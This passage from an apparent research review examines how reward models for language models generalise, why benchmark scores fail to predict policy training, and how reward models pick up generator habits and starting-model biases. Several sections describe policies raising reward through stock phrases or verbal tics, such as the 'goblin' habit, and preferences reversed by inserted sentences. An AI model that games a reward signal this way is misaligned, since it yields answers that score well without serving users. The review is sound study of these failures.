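Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ is a constant. The researchers trained both kinds from three language models on three datasets, then tested each on its own dataset and on five others. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the ordinary reward models fell from 76.6% on their own dataset to 66.3% on the others, and the implicit ones fell from 76.7% to 63.5%.

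Part of that ten-point fall may be because some datasets are harder than others. A fairer comparison holds the test fixed and varies the training data, as in the results for one small model, Gemma-2B. All three datasets in this table contain answers written by language models. GPT-4 labelled *UltraFeedback*, visitors to the Arena site labelled the Arena data, and crowdworkers labelled Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

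| Trained on | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on Arena | Tested on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 74.4% | 58.0% |
| Arena | 66.2% | 74.1% | 54.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 67.4% | 70.4% |

The reward model trained on *UltraFeedback*, which GPT-4 labeled, predicted Arena's human votes as well as the one trained on those votes. *UltraFeedback* is much larger, which probably helped, and its answers come from a pool of 17 models. On HH-RLHF, the same reward model was 12 points behind the one trained on that dataset. Training on human labels didn't prevent such gaps either, since the reward model trained on HH-RLHF was 14 points behind on *UltraFeedback*. The gaps were related more to how much the datasets differ than to whether people or a model labeled them. Some of that difference may be disagreement about what makes an answer good, which no reward model could overcome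 without being told whose preferences to predict.

Lin and colleagues also came close to testing a new generator. They kept the *UltraFeedback* prompts, replaced the answers with ones from two versions of Llama-3-8B, and had GPT-4 label them. The ordinary reward model again did better than the implicit one.

The difference also appeared in training. Each kind of reward model labelled a Gemma-2B policy's own answers to a new set of prompts, and the policy then trained on the resulting pairs. After two rounds, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the ordinary reward model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit reward model's labels.

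### New words and new subjects

A year later, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that the result depends on whether the wording or the subject changes. They trained both kinds of reward model on *UltraFeedback*, starting from six language models. To change the wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase or translate the test answers.

| Test answers | Ordinary reward models | Implicit reward models |
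|---|---|---|
| From UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward models did worse on new wording but better on new subjects. Ordinary reward models lost almost nine points when the text was reworded, supposedly without changing its meaning. Here too, the rewording may have removed real differences in quality, for instance by fixing a clumsy answer.

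A smaller experiment shows that the dependence on wording can be extreme. The researchers wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained reward models to prefer agreement. On paraphrases of those answers, the ordinary reward models were right every time, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

The reason lies in how a training step on one pair affects the score of another answer. A language model represents a text as a list of numbers, $h$. If training changes only the scoring layer of an ordinary reward model, one step on a pair changes the score of a new answer by

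$$\Delta r_{\text{new}}=\eta\,g\;h_{\text{new}}\cdot(h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}})$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite verdict. The new answer's words don't appear in the formula, only its representation. An implicit reward model can raise an answer's score only by making its exact words more likely, and this can take probability away from other words that mean the same.

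The formula also shows how an ordinary reward model scores an answer that wasn't in its training data. Suppose that $h$ has just two numbers, one for warning about a danger and one for technical detail, and that the answer with the tablet warning is (0.8, 0.5). In a training pair about cleaning products, the chosen answer carries a warning, and the difference between chosen and rejected is (1, 0.1). The dot product of this difference with the tablet answer's $h$ is 0.85, so training on the pair raises the tablet answer's score. In a pair about spreadsheets, labellers rejected an answer with a needless warning, and the difference is (−1, 0.1). The dot product is −0.75, so the score falls. The tablet answer's final score depends on the balance of such pairs, and therefore on the mix of subjects in the training data.

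A reward model gets these representations from the language model it starts from, so that language model strongly affects how well the reward model handles unfamiliar text.

Razin and colleagues also tested a common explanation for why implicit reward models are weak, which is that they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle in which a correct answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Implicit reward models told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, yet never produced a correct route. This supports the main objection to the pessimists, that a model can rank answers without being able to write them. But the test networks were of the same kind as those in training, so the experiment doesn't show that the models could still recognise correct routes in networks of a different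 kind.

The evidence on reasoning is similar to the evidence on chat. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that many reward models still perform worse when problems come from a new domain, are harder or have solutions in a different format. They single out models that output only a score, without a written critique.

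### Better scores but worse training

Accuracy matters because it should predict how well a reward model trains a policy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this with *RewardBench 2*, a new benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four. They used each of 17 of their own reward models to train the same policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences. Before PPO, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained by direct preference optimisation on the Tulu preference data averaged 60.3.

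Nine of the reward models started from a Tulu 3 model and trained on data that included the Tulu preference pairs. PPO used the prompts from those pairs too. The policies trained with these nine reward models scored between 59.5 and 60.7, although the reward models' own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. Past a modest level, a better benchmark score made no visible difference to the policy's score.

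The reward models that didn't match the policy did much worse. One had the highest benchmark score of any reward model, 72.9, but the policy trained with it ended at 54.5, close to its starting score. Another, which the researchers had deliberately made worse by reversing training labels, scored only 42.0 on the benchmark, yet the policy trained with it reached 56.4.

Seven of the 17 used identical training settings, so comparing them can show what mattered. Skywork is another collection of preference pairs, and Llama Instruct is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

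| Reward model started from | Trained on | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9, 71.9 | 54.5, 55.8 | 56.4, 55.7 |
| Tulu 3 | Tulu | 60.0, 59.1 | 59.5, 60.3 | 53.6, 53.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| Tulu 3 | Skywork | 65.6 | 58.5 | 49.2 |

Using a different starting model with the same preference data lowered the policy's score by 3 to 6 points, while leaving out the Tulu data with the same starting model lowered it by 1 to 2. The gap between starting models remained when the researchers weakened the penalty that keeps the policy close to its earlier version.

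For the last column, Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, and the reward model picked one. These tests differ from those used after PPO, so the two columns aren't comparable. The reward models from Llama Instruct did best here. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and performance in this selection task was 0.87.

The same reward model was therefore among the best at choosing between the policy's answers and among the worst at training that policy. It judged the untrained policy's answers very well, which rules out the simplest explanation for the poor training result, that a reward model from another lineage can't judge the policy's answers.

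Two other explanations fit. One is that best-of-16 selection limits the effect of a reward model's errors, because it can make an answer at most 16 times as likely. A kind of answer that the policy gives once in 10,000 tries can rise only to 16 in 10,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so if the reward model overrates that kind of answer, the policy can learn to give it most of the time. The other is that the mismatched reward models ranked the policy's answers correctly but gave them all similar scores. Selection needs only the ranking, but reinforcement learning is slow when scores hardly vary, according to the proof in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Malik and colleagues don't determine which explanation is right. They report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide a policy that improved briefly and then got worse.

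### What lineage has to do with circularity

The results of this experiment favour matching, but they concern starting weights more than data, so they don't show that everything should be kept in one family of models. The largest losses occurred between reward models trained on identical preference pairs, and no choice of prompts and answers would have prevented them.

The mismatch occurs even between closely related models. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. (The experiments included only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, so they didn't cover more distant ones.) Two of the nine successful reward models started from a later stage of Tulu 3 than the policy had reached, and they worked as well as the others. So a reward model can apparently be slightly further along in the same training sequence than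 its policy without harm.

The smaller loss, from leaving out the Tulu pairs, does come from a change in training data. Malik and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the reward model's prompts and those used in PPO. But the Tulu pairs also include answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, so the loss could equally come from missing on-policy answers, which would fit the on-policy argument. The two datasets also differ in size and labels.

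This experiment provides some evidence that circular data is harmless. The Tulu data consist of 270,000 pairs of model-written answers labelled by GPT-4o, and reward models trained on them improved the policy as much as direct preference optimisation did. But no reward model was trained on human labels for the same pairs, so we can't tell whether human labels would have worked better.

Matching may also do harm that these nine tests can't measure. A policy and a reward model with the same ancestor start with much the same representations and gaps in knowledge. If their ancestor never learned that crushing a slow-release tablet is dangerous, the policy will leave out the warning and the reward model will have little basis for penalising the omission. Training will still go smoothly, and results on tests of maths, coding and instruction-following will improve. A reward model from another lineage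 might have penalised the omission, yet it would have looked worse in this experiment.

### Answers that people rate alike

As a policy improves, its answers become more similar in quality, and the reward model has to distinguish between nearly equal answers. *Artificial Hivemind* tests this with 50 open-ended prompts and 15 deliberately varied answers to each. Twenty-five people rated each of the 750 answers from 1 to 5. Jiang and colleagues compared the average ratings with the scores of six reward models that ranked near the top of the original RewardBench.

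The reward models' scores had an average correlation of 0.33 with people's ratings, ranging from 0.08 to 0.46. The predictability of the answers, measured separately with each of 56 ordinary language models, had an average correlation of 0.36 with the ratings. On these prompts, then, the typical reward model predicted people's ratings no better than an ordinary language model's estimate of how likely the text was.

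The figure of 0.33 probably understates the reward models' ability because it pools answers to different prompts. Preference training compares only answers to the same prompt, so a score of 2 on one prompt doesn't necessarily indicate a better answer than a score of 1 on another.

Jiang and colleagues then looked at answers of similar quality and answers that divided the raters. They conclude that reward models agree less with people on both.

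| Answers included | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.33 |
| The 598 left after removing the highest and lowest rated | 0.21 |
| The most similar 40%, chosen within each prompt | 0.28 to 0.33 |
| The most similar 40%, chosen across all prompts | 0.10 to 0.16 |
| The 30 with the most disagreement | About 0 to 0.38 |

The ranges come from different ways of selecting the answers. When answers were selected within each prompt, as they would be in training, the correlation barely fell. For disagreement, the correlation disappeared by one measure and rose slightly by another.

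Much of the fall from 0.33 to 0.21 is what arithmetic would produce anyway. Removing extreme ratings leaves less variation to predict, which lowers a correlation even if the reward model is just as reliable on the answers that remain. If $u$ is the spread of the remaining ratings divided by the original spread, a correlation of $\rho$ becomes

$$\frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}$$

If ratings follow a bell curve, keeping only the middle 80% reduces their standard deviation to about 0.66 of its original value (the ratio $u$), which lowers a correlation of 0.33 to 0.22. Average ratings also vary less among answers that divide people, because ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 average 3. The experiment shows that reward models track ratings of open-ended answers loosely, but it offers little evidence that they are especially weak on near-equal answers.

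Even loose tracking is enough to narrow the range of answers a policy gives. If people split evenly between two metaphors, a reward model should score them equally. If it scores one higher, reinforcement learning will push the policy towards that metaphor even though people don't prefer it. Malik and colleagues test for this with questions such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where the gap in score between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among right answers. The best versions of their own reward models scored from 49 to 88 on these questions, depending on the starting model and the data.

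### Why a benchmark can miss the failure

Developers normally look for such failures with a benchmark. Malik and colleagues built theirs more carefully than most. About 70% of its prompts are unpublished messages from real users, so they don't have the same gaps as machine-written prompts. But the answers come almost entirely from 20 language models, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral, GPT-4o and Claude models, and models from the same few families wrote much of the data that reward models train on.

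If none of the 20 models writes the tablet warning, the benchmark can't show whether a reward model raises or lowers an answer's score for including it, and neither can pairs held back from training. Adding models to the 20 helps only if one of them writes the warning.

Even if the warning appears, the benchmark may not reveal the mistake. It has 1,865 prompts. If one in 1,000 depended on such a warning, there would be about two of them, and getting both wrong would lower overall accuracy by 0.1 points. That is much less than the one-point difference between two reward models trained from Llama Instruct with the same data and settings.

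The labels can also hide mistakes. On factual questions, GPT-4o decided which answers were accurate, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of cases where Claude disagreed. This removes many errors, but not those that come from a false belief both models hold. A reward model that shares the belief is then scored as correct.

The researchers also produced many of the wrong answers by telling a model to include subtle errors. They found that reward models caught these errors more easily than those that models made unprompted. A benchmark built mostly from planted errors would therefore overstate how well a reward model detects the unprompted errors that occur in training. The same caution applies to training pairs made by asking a model to spoil an answer.

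Using several benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. When Malik and colleagues ran the 17 reward models through three other benchmarks, one of them partly built from human votes, the results agreed closely, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.98. The reward models from Llama Instruct that later failed in PPO scored high on all the benchmarks, and their failure showed up only when someone trained a policy with them.

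Testing for a missing contrast requires a different method, which uses answers from outside the pool of generators. For example, a pharmacist could add the warning to one of the policy's answers, and the developer could check whether the score rises. But someone has to suspect the gap first.

LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar text automatically from the reward model's scores alone. Their method flags a prompt and its two answers as unfamiliar when both answers score low, because they expected familiar text to score higher. Given one ordinary example and one partly translated example, it identified the translated one 73% of the time when only the answers were in another language and 63% when only the prompt was, compared with 50% for guessing. The weak result isn't surprising, since Bradley–Terry training uses only the difference between two answers' scores and doesn't fix their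 overall level.

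## Do reward models learn their generators' habits instead of quality?

Reward models do learn generator habits, but the usual effect on scores looks modest. In some datasets, the names of the two generators predict people's choices about as well as a trained judge does. Reward models trained on people's choices pick up the habits too, so the effect doesn't depend on machine labels. Some preferences that look like generator habits come from the language model the reward model started from.

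### A stock phrase

Suppose one generator writes better answers than another and wins 80% of their pairs. It also opens every answer with "Great question!", which the other never does. A reward model that can detect only the phrase has one weight $w$ to learn, and Bradley–Terry training sets it so that the predicted probability matches the win rate:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}=0.8,\qquad w=\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx 1.39$$

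If two answers are equally good but only one has the phrase, the reward model now predicts an 80% chance that people prefer the one with the phrase, even though the phrase never influenced anyone's choice. A policy can raise its score by 1.39 by adding those two words.

A reward model can avoid rewarding the stronger generator's phrase if it has a visible sign of quality to use instead. Suppose the stronger generator writes the better answer in 87.5% of pairs, and labellers pick the better answer 90% of the time. The stronger generator then wins 80% of pairs (0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1). A reward model that can tell which answer is better still gives the phrase no weight, because labellers are equally accurate whichever generator wrote the better answer. This works only because the weaker generator sometimes writes the better answer; otherwise, the data couldn't separate the phrase from quality.

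The reward model also has to see quality very accurately:

| What the reward model can detect | Weight on the phrase | Predicted preference for the phrase between equally good answers |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase only | 1.39 | 80% |
| The phrase, and which answer is better, 80% accurately | 1.18 | 77% |
| The same, 95% accurately | 0.68 | 66% |
| The same, 99% accurately | 0.24 | 56% |
| The same, always accurately | 0 | 50% |

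When a reward model judges quality imperfectly, using the phrase improves its predictions, because the phrase suggests that an answer came from the stronger generator. Such an answer has a good chance of being better even if it looks worse. Relying on the phrase leads to mistakes only when a policy learns to add it to answers that are no better.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of a reward favouring a verbal tic. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per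 response as elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a model trained on preference pairs, so the case is better evidence of how a policy responds to a rewarded habit than of how a reward model acquires one.

Stock phrases can sway trained reward models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes reversing the models' preferences by adding a reassuring sentence to the worse answer and a warning to the better one.

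### Predicting the label from the generator's name

Some preference datasets closely resemble the made-up example. *Style over Substance* (2026) examines one that compares written descriptions of emotions. A simple classifier can identify which system wrote a description from its words with 99.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 14.3%. A predictor given only the names of the two systems scores 65.5 at predicting which description is preferred, while a fine-tuned judge that reads the text scores 66.5. Length alone scores 56.1, so the generator's identity predicts preferences much better than the familiar bias towards long answers does.

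The pattern is even stronger in video. *IsoVRBench* (2026) reports that the names of the two generators alone predict between 74.1% and 78.2% of human preferences on existing benchmarks. On each benchmark, this is more accurate than VideoReward, a reward model that takes the videos as input. On one of them, the strongest generator wins 80.9% of its comparisons and the weakest wins 16.8%, so the 80% in the stock-phrase example is not extreme.

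These results show how much a reward model could gain by recognising generators, but not how much it relies on doing so. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) come closer to measuring that. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people chose between answers from 21 language models, and trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of it. Each pair of answers was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five, so they could compare how well the reward model predicted people's choices with and without training on that pair.

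The generators' identity was the best predictor of what the reward model memorised, apart from how strongly the user had preferred one answer. When people had rejected an answer from a generally well-liked model, the reward model did much worse on pairs it hadn't trained on, but only moderately worse on pairs it had. It seems to have learned which models people usually like and then memorised the exceptions. In the stock-phrase example, the exceptions would be the 20% of pairs that the stronger generator loses.

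All the labels in PRISM came from people, so a reward model can learn generator habits without machine labels, as long as people like some generators more than others. Verhoeven and colleagues also studied a dataset in which a single model wrote all four answers to each prompt, so the reward model couldn't use the generator's identity. It instead picked up another incidental feature of the data, whether a user had joined in a second recruitment wave aimed at less educated people. These findings are associations, and with only five held-out runs per pair, the individual estimates are noisy.

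Some recipes for synthetic data make the problem as bad as it can be. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested one in which GPT-4o always wrote the chosen answer and the model being trained always wrote the rejected one. The stronger generator then wins 100% of the pairs, so the formula puts no upper limit on $w$. In direct preference optimisation on these pairs, the training loss dropped to almost zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could easily tell chosen answers from rejected ones. When the model wrote both answers and a reward model ranked them, the loss fell slowly. Average scores on general tests were nearly the same with either recipe, so they did not show that one model had found a shortcut.

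### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

A reward model can learn its generators' habits by recognising a generator or by learning to score a feature that many generators share. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five such features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*: length, list formatting (which they call structure), jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) and vagueness.

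To isolate each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing these two versions is fairer than comparing either with the original, because GPT-4o has rewritten both. They did this for 100 prompts per feature and collected three human judgements of each pair. They then scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference collection.

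On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the judges on 39.4% of the pairs. They picked the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people picked it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the rates were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models picked the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people picked it about as often, so this preference was hardly a mistake in this test.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer in a pair was formatted as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. A reward model trained on these features alone would learn a weight of 0.64 for lists and 0.18 for jargon. The researchers conclude that reward models exaggerate small imbalances like these. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred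 was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people.

The figures for jargon suggest a slightly different explanation. If two versions differ only in jargon, a reward model with even a slight but steady preference for it would pick the jargon version nearly every time. The four reward models' average of 47.5% suggests that they had no consistent preference for jargon. They lacked people's dislike of it, which they could hardly have learned from data that favour jargon 54.4% of the time.

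It is also unclear whether people or models chose the preferred answers in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the choices in the Skywork collection as human, but *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) lists the same collection as synthetic. Part of the imbalance may therefore come from a model's labels.

To correct the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The chosen answer stayed as it was. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature, in some cases mixed with pairs from Arena. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the original RewardBench barely changed. The results for the separate features were uneven:

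| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in points | 95% interval | Pairs on which all three judges agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 | 57% |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 | 32% |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 | 16% |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 | 22% |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 | 42% |

The last column follows from the agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report. For length and sycophancy, the three judges rarely all agreed, so some of the supposed errors are differences of taste. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce.

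The method can overshoot because the added pairs penalize the feature, and too many of them make its weight negative. If answers with the stock phrase win 800 of 1,000 pairs, adding 600 pairs in which they lose evens the count and brings the phrase's weight to zero. Adding 1,000 instead makes it 800 wins and 1,200 losses, and the weight becomes −0.41. This may have happened with lists and sycophancy, which the reward models had not been choosing more often than people did. *DynaCF* (2026) uses a more adaptive version, which makes superficial changes to the answers during training, measures how much the scores change, and reweights the pairs whose scores change a lot.

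GPT-4o wrote the corrective pairs, so model-written data can correct a habit as well as spread one. But someone first had to notice the habit and decide that people dislike it.

### Sensitivity to one model's style

A developer can't list every habit of every generator. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, therefore measured style without naming any features. They took an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and computed how probable it was under a language model $m$, per byte of text:

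$$s_m=\frac{\log P_m(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

A plain, predictable answer is probable under any language model, so this number alone says little about style. They subtracted the median for the other models in a panel of ten from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families:

$$\Delta s_m=s_m-\underset{p\neq m}{\text{median}}\;s_p$$

A high value means the answer is more typical of model $m$ than of the other models. The researchers then checked whether reward models gave such answers higher scores, using 2,400 preference pairs (4,800 answers) with text from 24 generators.

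For each of five reward models, the average size of the correlation across the ten language models was between 0.08 and 0.12. Squaring a correlation roughly measures how much of the variation in the ranking is associated with style, which here is about 1%. Each reward model also had stronger correlations with at least one language model, roughly 0.2 to 0.4 in size, or 4% to 16% of the variation.

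If scores and style followed a joint bell curve, the answer more typical of a model would get the higher score in 53% of pairs at a correlation of 0.1, and in 63% at the strongest correlation, 0.37. With no relation, it would be 50%. Both figures are well below the 80% in the stock-phrase example.

| Reward model | Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B style | Llama-3.1-8B style | Llama-2-7B style | Starting model's own style |
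|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| DeBERTa | DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.16 | Not in panel |

All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, whatever model they had started from. Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models learn the styles of the models that wrote their training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the DeBERTa reward model dates from 2023 and can't have learned from examples written by Qwen2.5, which came out in 2024. Its scores still have a correlation of 0.18 with how typical the text is of Qwen2.5-7B.

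The three Skywork reward models may have been right to score text in Llama 2's style lower, because newer models generally write better answers than Llama 2. The measure removes what all language models predict well, but it doesn't control for the quality of the answers. So we can't tell from the correlations how much of the preference is a mistake.

### Why removing one direction isn't enough

Fein and colleagues could correct several simpler biases without retraining. For length, they collected a reward model's internal representations of long and short answers, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to a direction $p$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from the representation $h$ of every answer before scoring it:

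$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

The reward model AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a correct maths solution to an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct one was concise, but only 56.2% of the time when it was wordy. Its developers had trained it not to favour long answers, which apparently left it biased against them. After a correction, its accuracy rose to 75.5% when the correct solution was wordy and barely changed when it was concise.

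The same trick is risky for a generator's style, because style and quality tend to come together. Say a reward model represents an answer by two numbers, quality $q$ and habit $s$, and scores it as $2q+s$. The stronger generator is ahead on both by the same amount. Subtracting the other generator's average from its average therefore gives a direction that is half quality and half habit. With that direction removed, the score becomes

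$$0.5q-0.5s$$

The weight on quality has dropped by three quarters, and answers with the habit now lose points for it. With length, the researchers avoided this problem by comparing wordy and concise versions of the same correct solution. Rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its content is much harder. Style also depends on the prompt. A model might habitually use a list in a reply about travel and a string of caveats in one about medicine, and a single direction is unlikely to capture both.

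Fein and colleagues make this argument about entanglement, but their measurements only partly support it. They trained a classifier to detect style from the reward models' representations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.66 and 0.85 before they removed one direction from the representations, and between 0.53 and 0.62 after. For length, which they regard as fixable, the scores after removal were between 0.51 and 0.77. So one direction seems to hold much of what a simple classifier can detect about style. They don't report how removing it affects the reward models' scores.

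### What the starting model contributes

A reward model can also have biases that don't come from its preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

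The underlying language models differed in the same way even before instruction tuning. In direct comparisons of the instruction-tuned versions, the Llama model favoured "freedom" more and the Gemma model favoured "love" more in all 21 pairings.

To rule out the preference data as the cause, Christian and colleagues trained two reward models, one from a small Llama model and one from a small Gemma model, on the same 77,000 Skywork pairs with identical settings. The gap between the two models' values was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. Further training on the same pairs would probably not have closed it.

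Training on more pairs helped, but with a second preference collection, it took about 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma. That many pairs didn't close the gap between a Qwen reward model and either of the others. Two published reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, their developers had used a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write, and this may also have preserved its values.

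This fits the earlier point about missing contrasts, since few preference pairs differ mainly in whether they praise love or freedom. The result is strong evidence that some of a reward model's preferences come from its starting model, but it concerns one-word answers to questions about values. It can't explain the preference for Qwen2.5's style, because reward models with different starting models share it.

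Malik and colleagues found that both the starting model and the training data influenced which answers reward models favoured. Their reward models favoured answers written by their own starting model slightly more than other reward models did. This resembles, but is milder than, the preference that model labellers can have for their own family. Reward models trained on the Tulu pairs, which include Tulu's own answers, also favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on Skywork pairs did. The preference for the starting model's answers remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

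### Traits that pass through generated answers

The starting model and the generated data are not fully separate causes, because developers often fine-tune the starting model on another model's answers. Shimabucoro and colleagues studied what a model picks up this way, which they call passive inheritance. In their 2024 experiments, they trained student models on answers that Llama 2 and Mixtral models gave to 52,000 ordinary prompts, none of which were meant to bring out a particular trait.

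The student models still changed. The average length of their answers more than doubled in some cases, one measure of overall social bias changed by up to 36%, and a measure of toxicity rose by up to 40%. Answer length changed less in models trained on their own answers than in models trained on another model's.

But the students did not always become more like their teachers. A student's social bias could fall even when its teacher's was higher. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score for bias about disability rose from 7.7% to 13.9% after it trained on answers from a smaller Llama 2 model. So a developer can't predict which traits a model will acquire just by looking at the generator's.

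Training on another model's answers also changed how the models judged answers, by a few points in most cases. After training on Llama 2's answers, Mixtral picked answers from Llama 2 models 43.8% of the time, up from 39.4%, and its agreement with people fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. Llama 2's preferences shifted towards Mixtral's answers after it trained on them, and its agreement with people rose from 51.9% to 56.5%. A reward model built on one of these trained models could start out with similar preferences, although the researchers tested the models only as judges.

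### How much comes from generated data?

Generated answers are part of the cause, since a reward model can only learn to score a habit that appears in its training pairs. But none of these experiments compares reward models trained on model-written answers with ones trained on human-written answers. Human writers have habits too, and a reward model trained on pairs of texts by a popular columnist and an unpopular one could also learn the writers' habits instead of quality.

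Model-written data add scale and regularity. One generator can write hundreds of thousands of answers with the same opening, so the habit is easy to detect. Qiu and colleagues found that models differ more in style than in content, so a pair of answers from two generators often gives the reward model a clear contrast in style and a faint one in substance, much like the upper rows of the stock-phrase table.

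The size of the effect depends largely on how developers build the pairs. If a stronger model always writes the chosen answer, the reward model needs to learn little besides that model's style. As a precaution, Cui and colleagues included strong and weak models from the same series, which helps prevent this. Suppose the strong and weak models use the same stock phrase, and the strong one wins 80% of its pairs while the weak one wins 20% of an equal number. The phrase then wins half the time overall, and its weight in the reward model is zero.

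Having one model write both answers also helps, which counts in favour of the most circular pipelines. A phrase that opens every answer cancels out when the answers are compared, as the tablet warning does when every answer includes it. But a policy that begins to vary its openings could still exploit whatever weight the reward model gave the phrase at the start. Habits that appear in only some of the generator's answers don't cancel out. OpenAI's goblins were one such habit, since only some of the model's answers to the same problem mentioned them.

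## Do model labellers favour answers from their own family?

Suppose a developer uses GPT-4o to label pairs of answers, some of which came from GPT-4o or from models trained on its output. The labels may then partly reflect preferences that have already shaped the answers, and so add less outside information than they seem to.

Most studies find that language models favour their own family's answers, but the measured effect ranges from almost nothing to nearly three places in a ranking of eight. Nearly all of these studies test judges used to evaluate other models, so it is largely an inference that a reward model would pick up the bias from a judge's labels.

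*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the reasoning. It writes a model labeller's judgement of an answer $x$ as

$$R_{\text{AI}}(x)=R^*(x)+\delta(x)$$

where $R^*$ is the answer's real quality and $\delta$ is a consistent bias, such as a liking for long answers. The reward model learns the sum, and reinforcement learning raises both parts because it can't tell them apart.

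### Telling bias from quality

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer doesn't measure this, because a strong model's answers may really be better.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer medical questions and rank all the answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus first by a wide margin. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the competing answers, but this was still higher than the other judges ranked them.

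Researchers therefore need a separate estimate of each answer's quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each judge's verdicts with reference verdicts, and finds self-preference even in models trained to reason at length. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusts for quality statistically, and finds that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers too high, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. Llama and Mistral models showed no preference for answers from their own families.

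### Judges and their students

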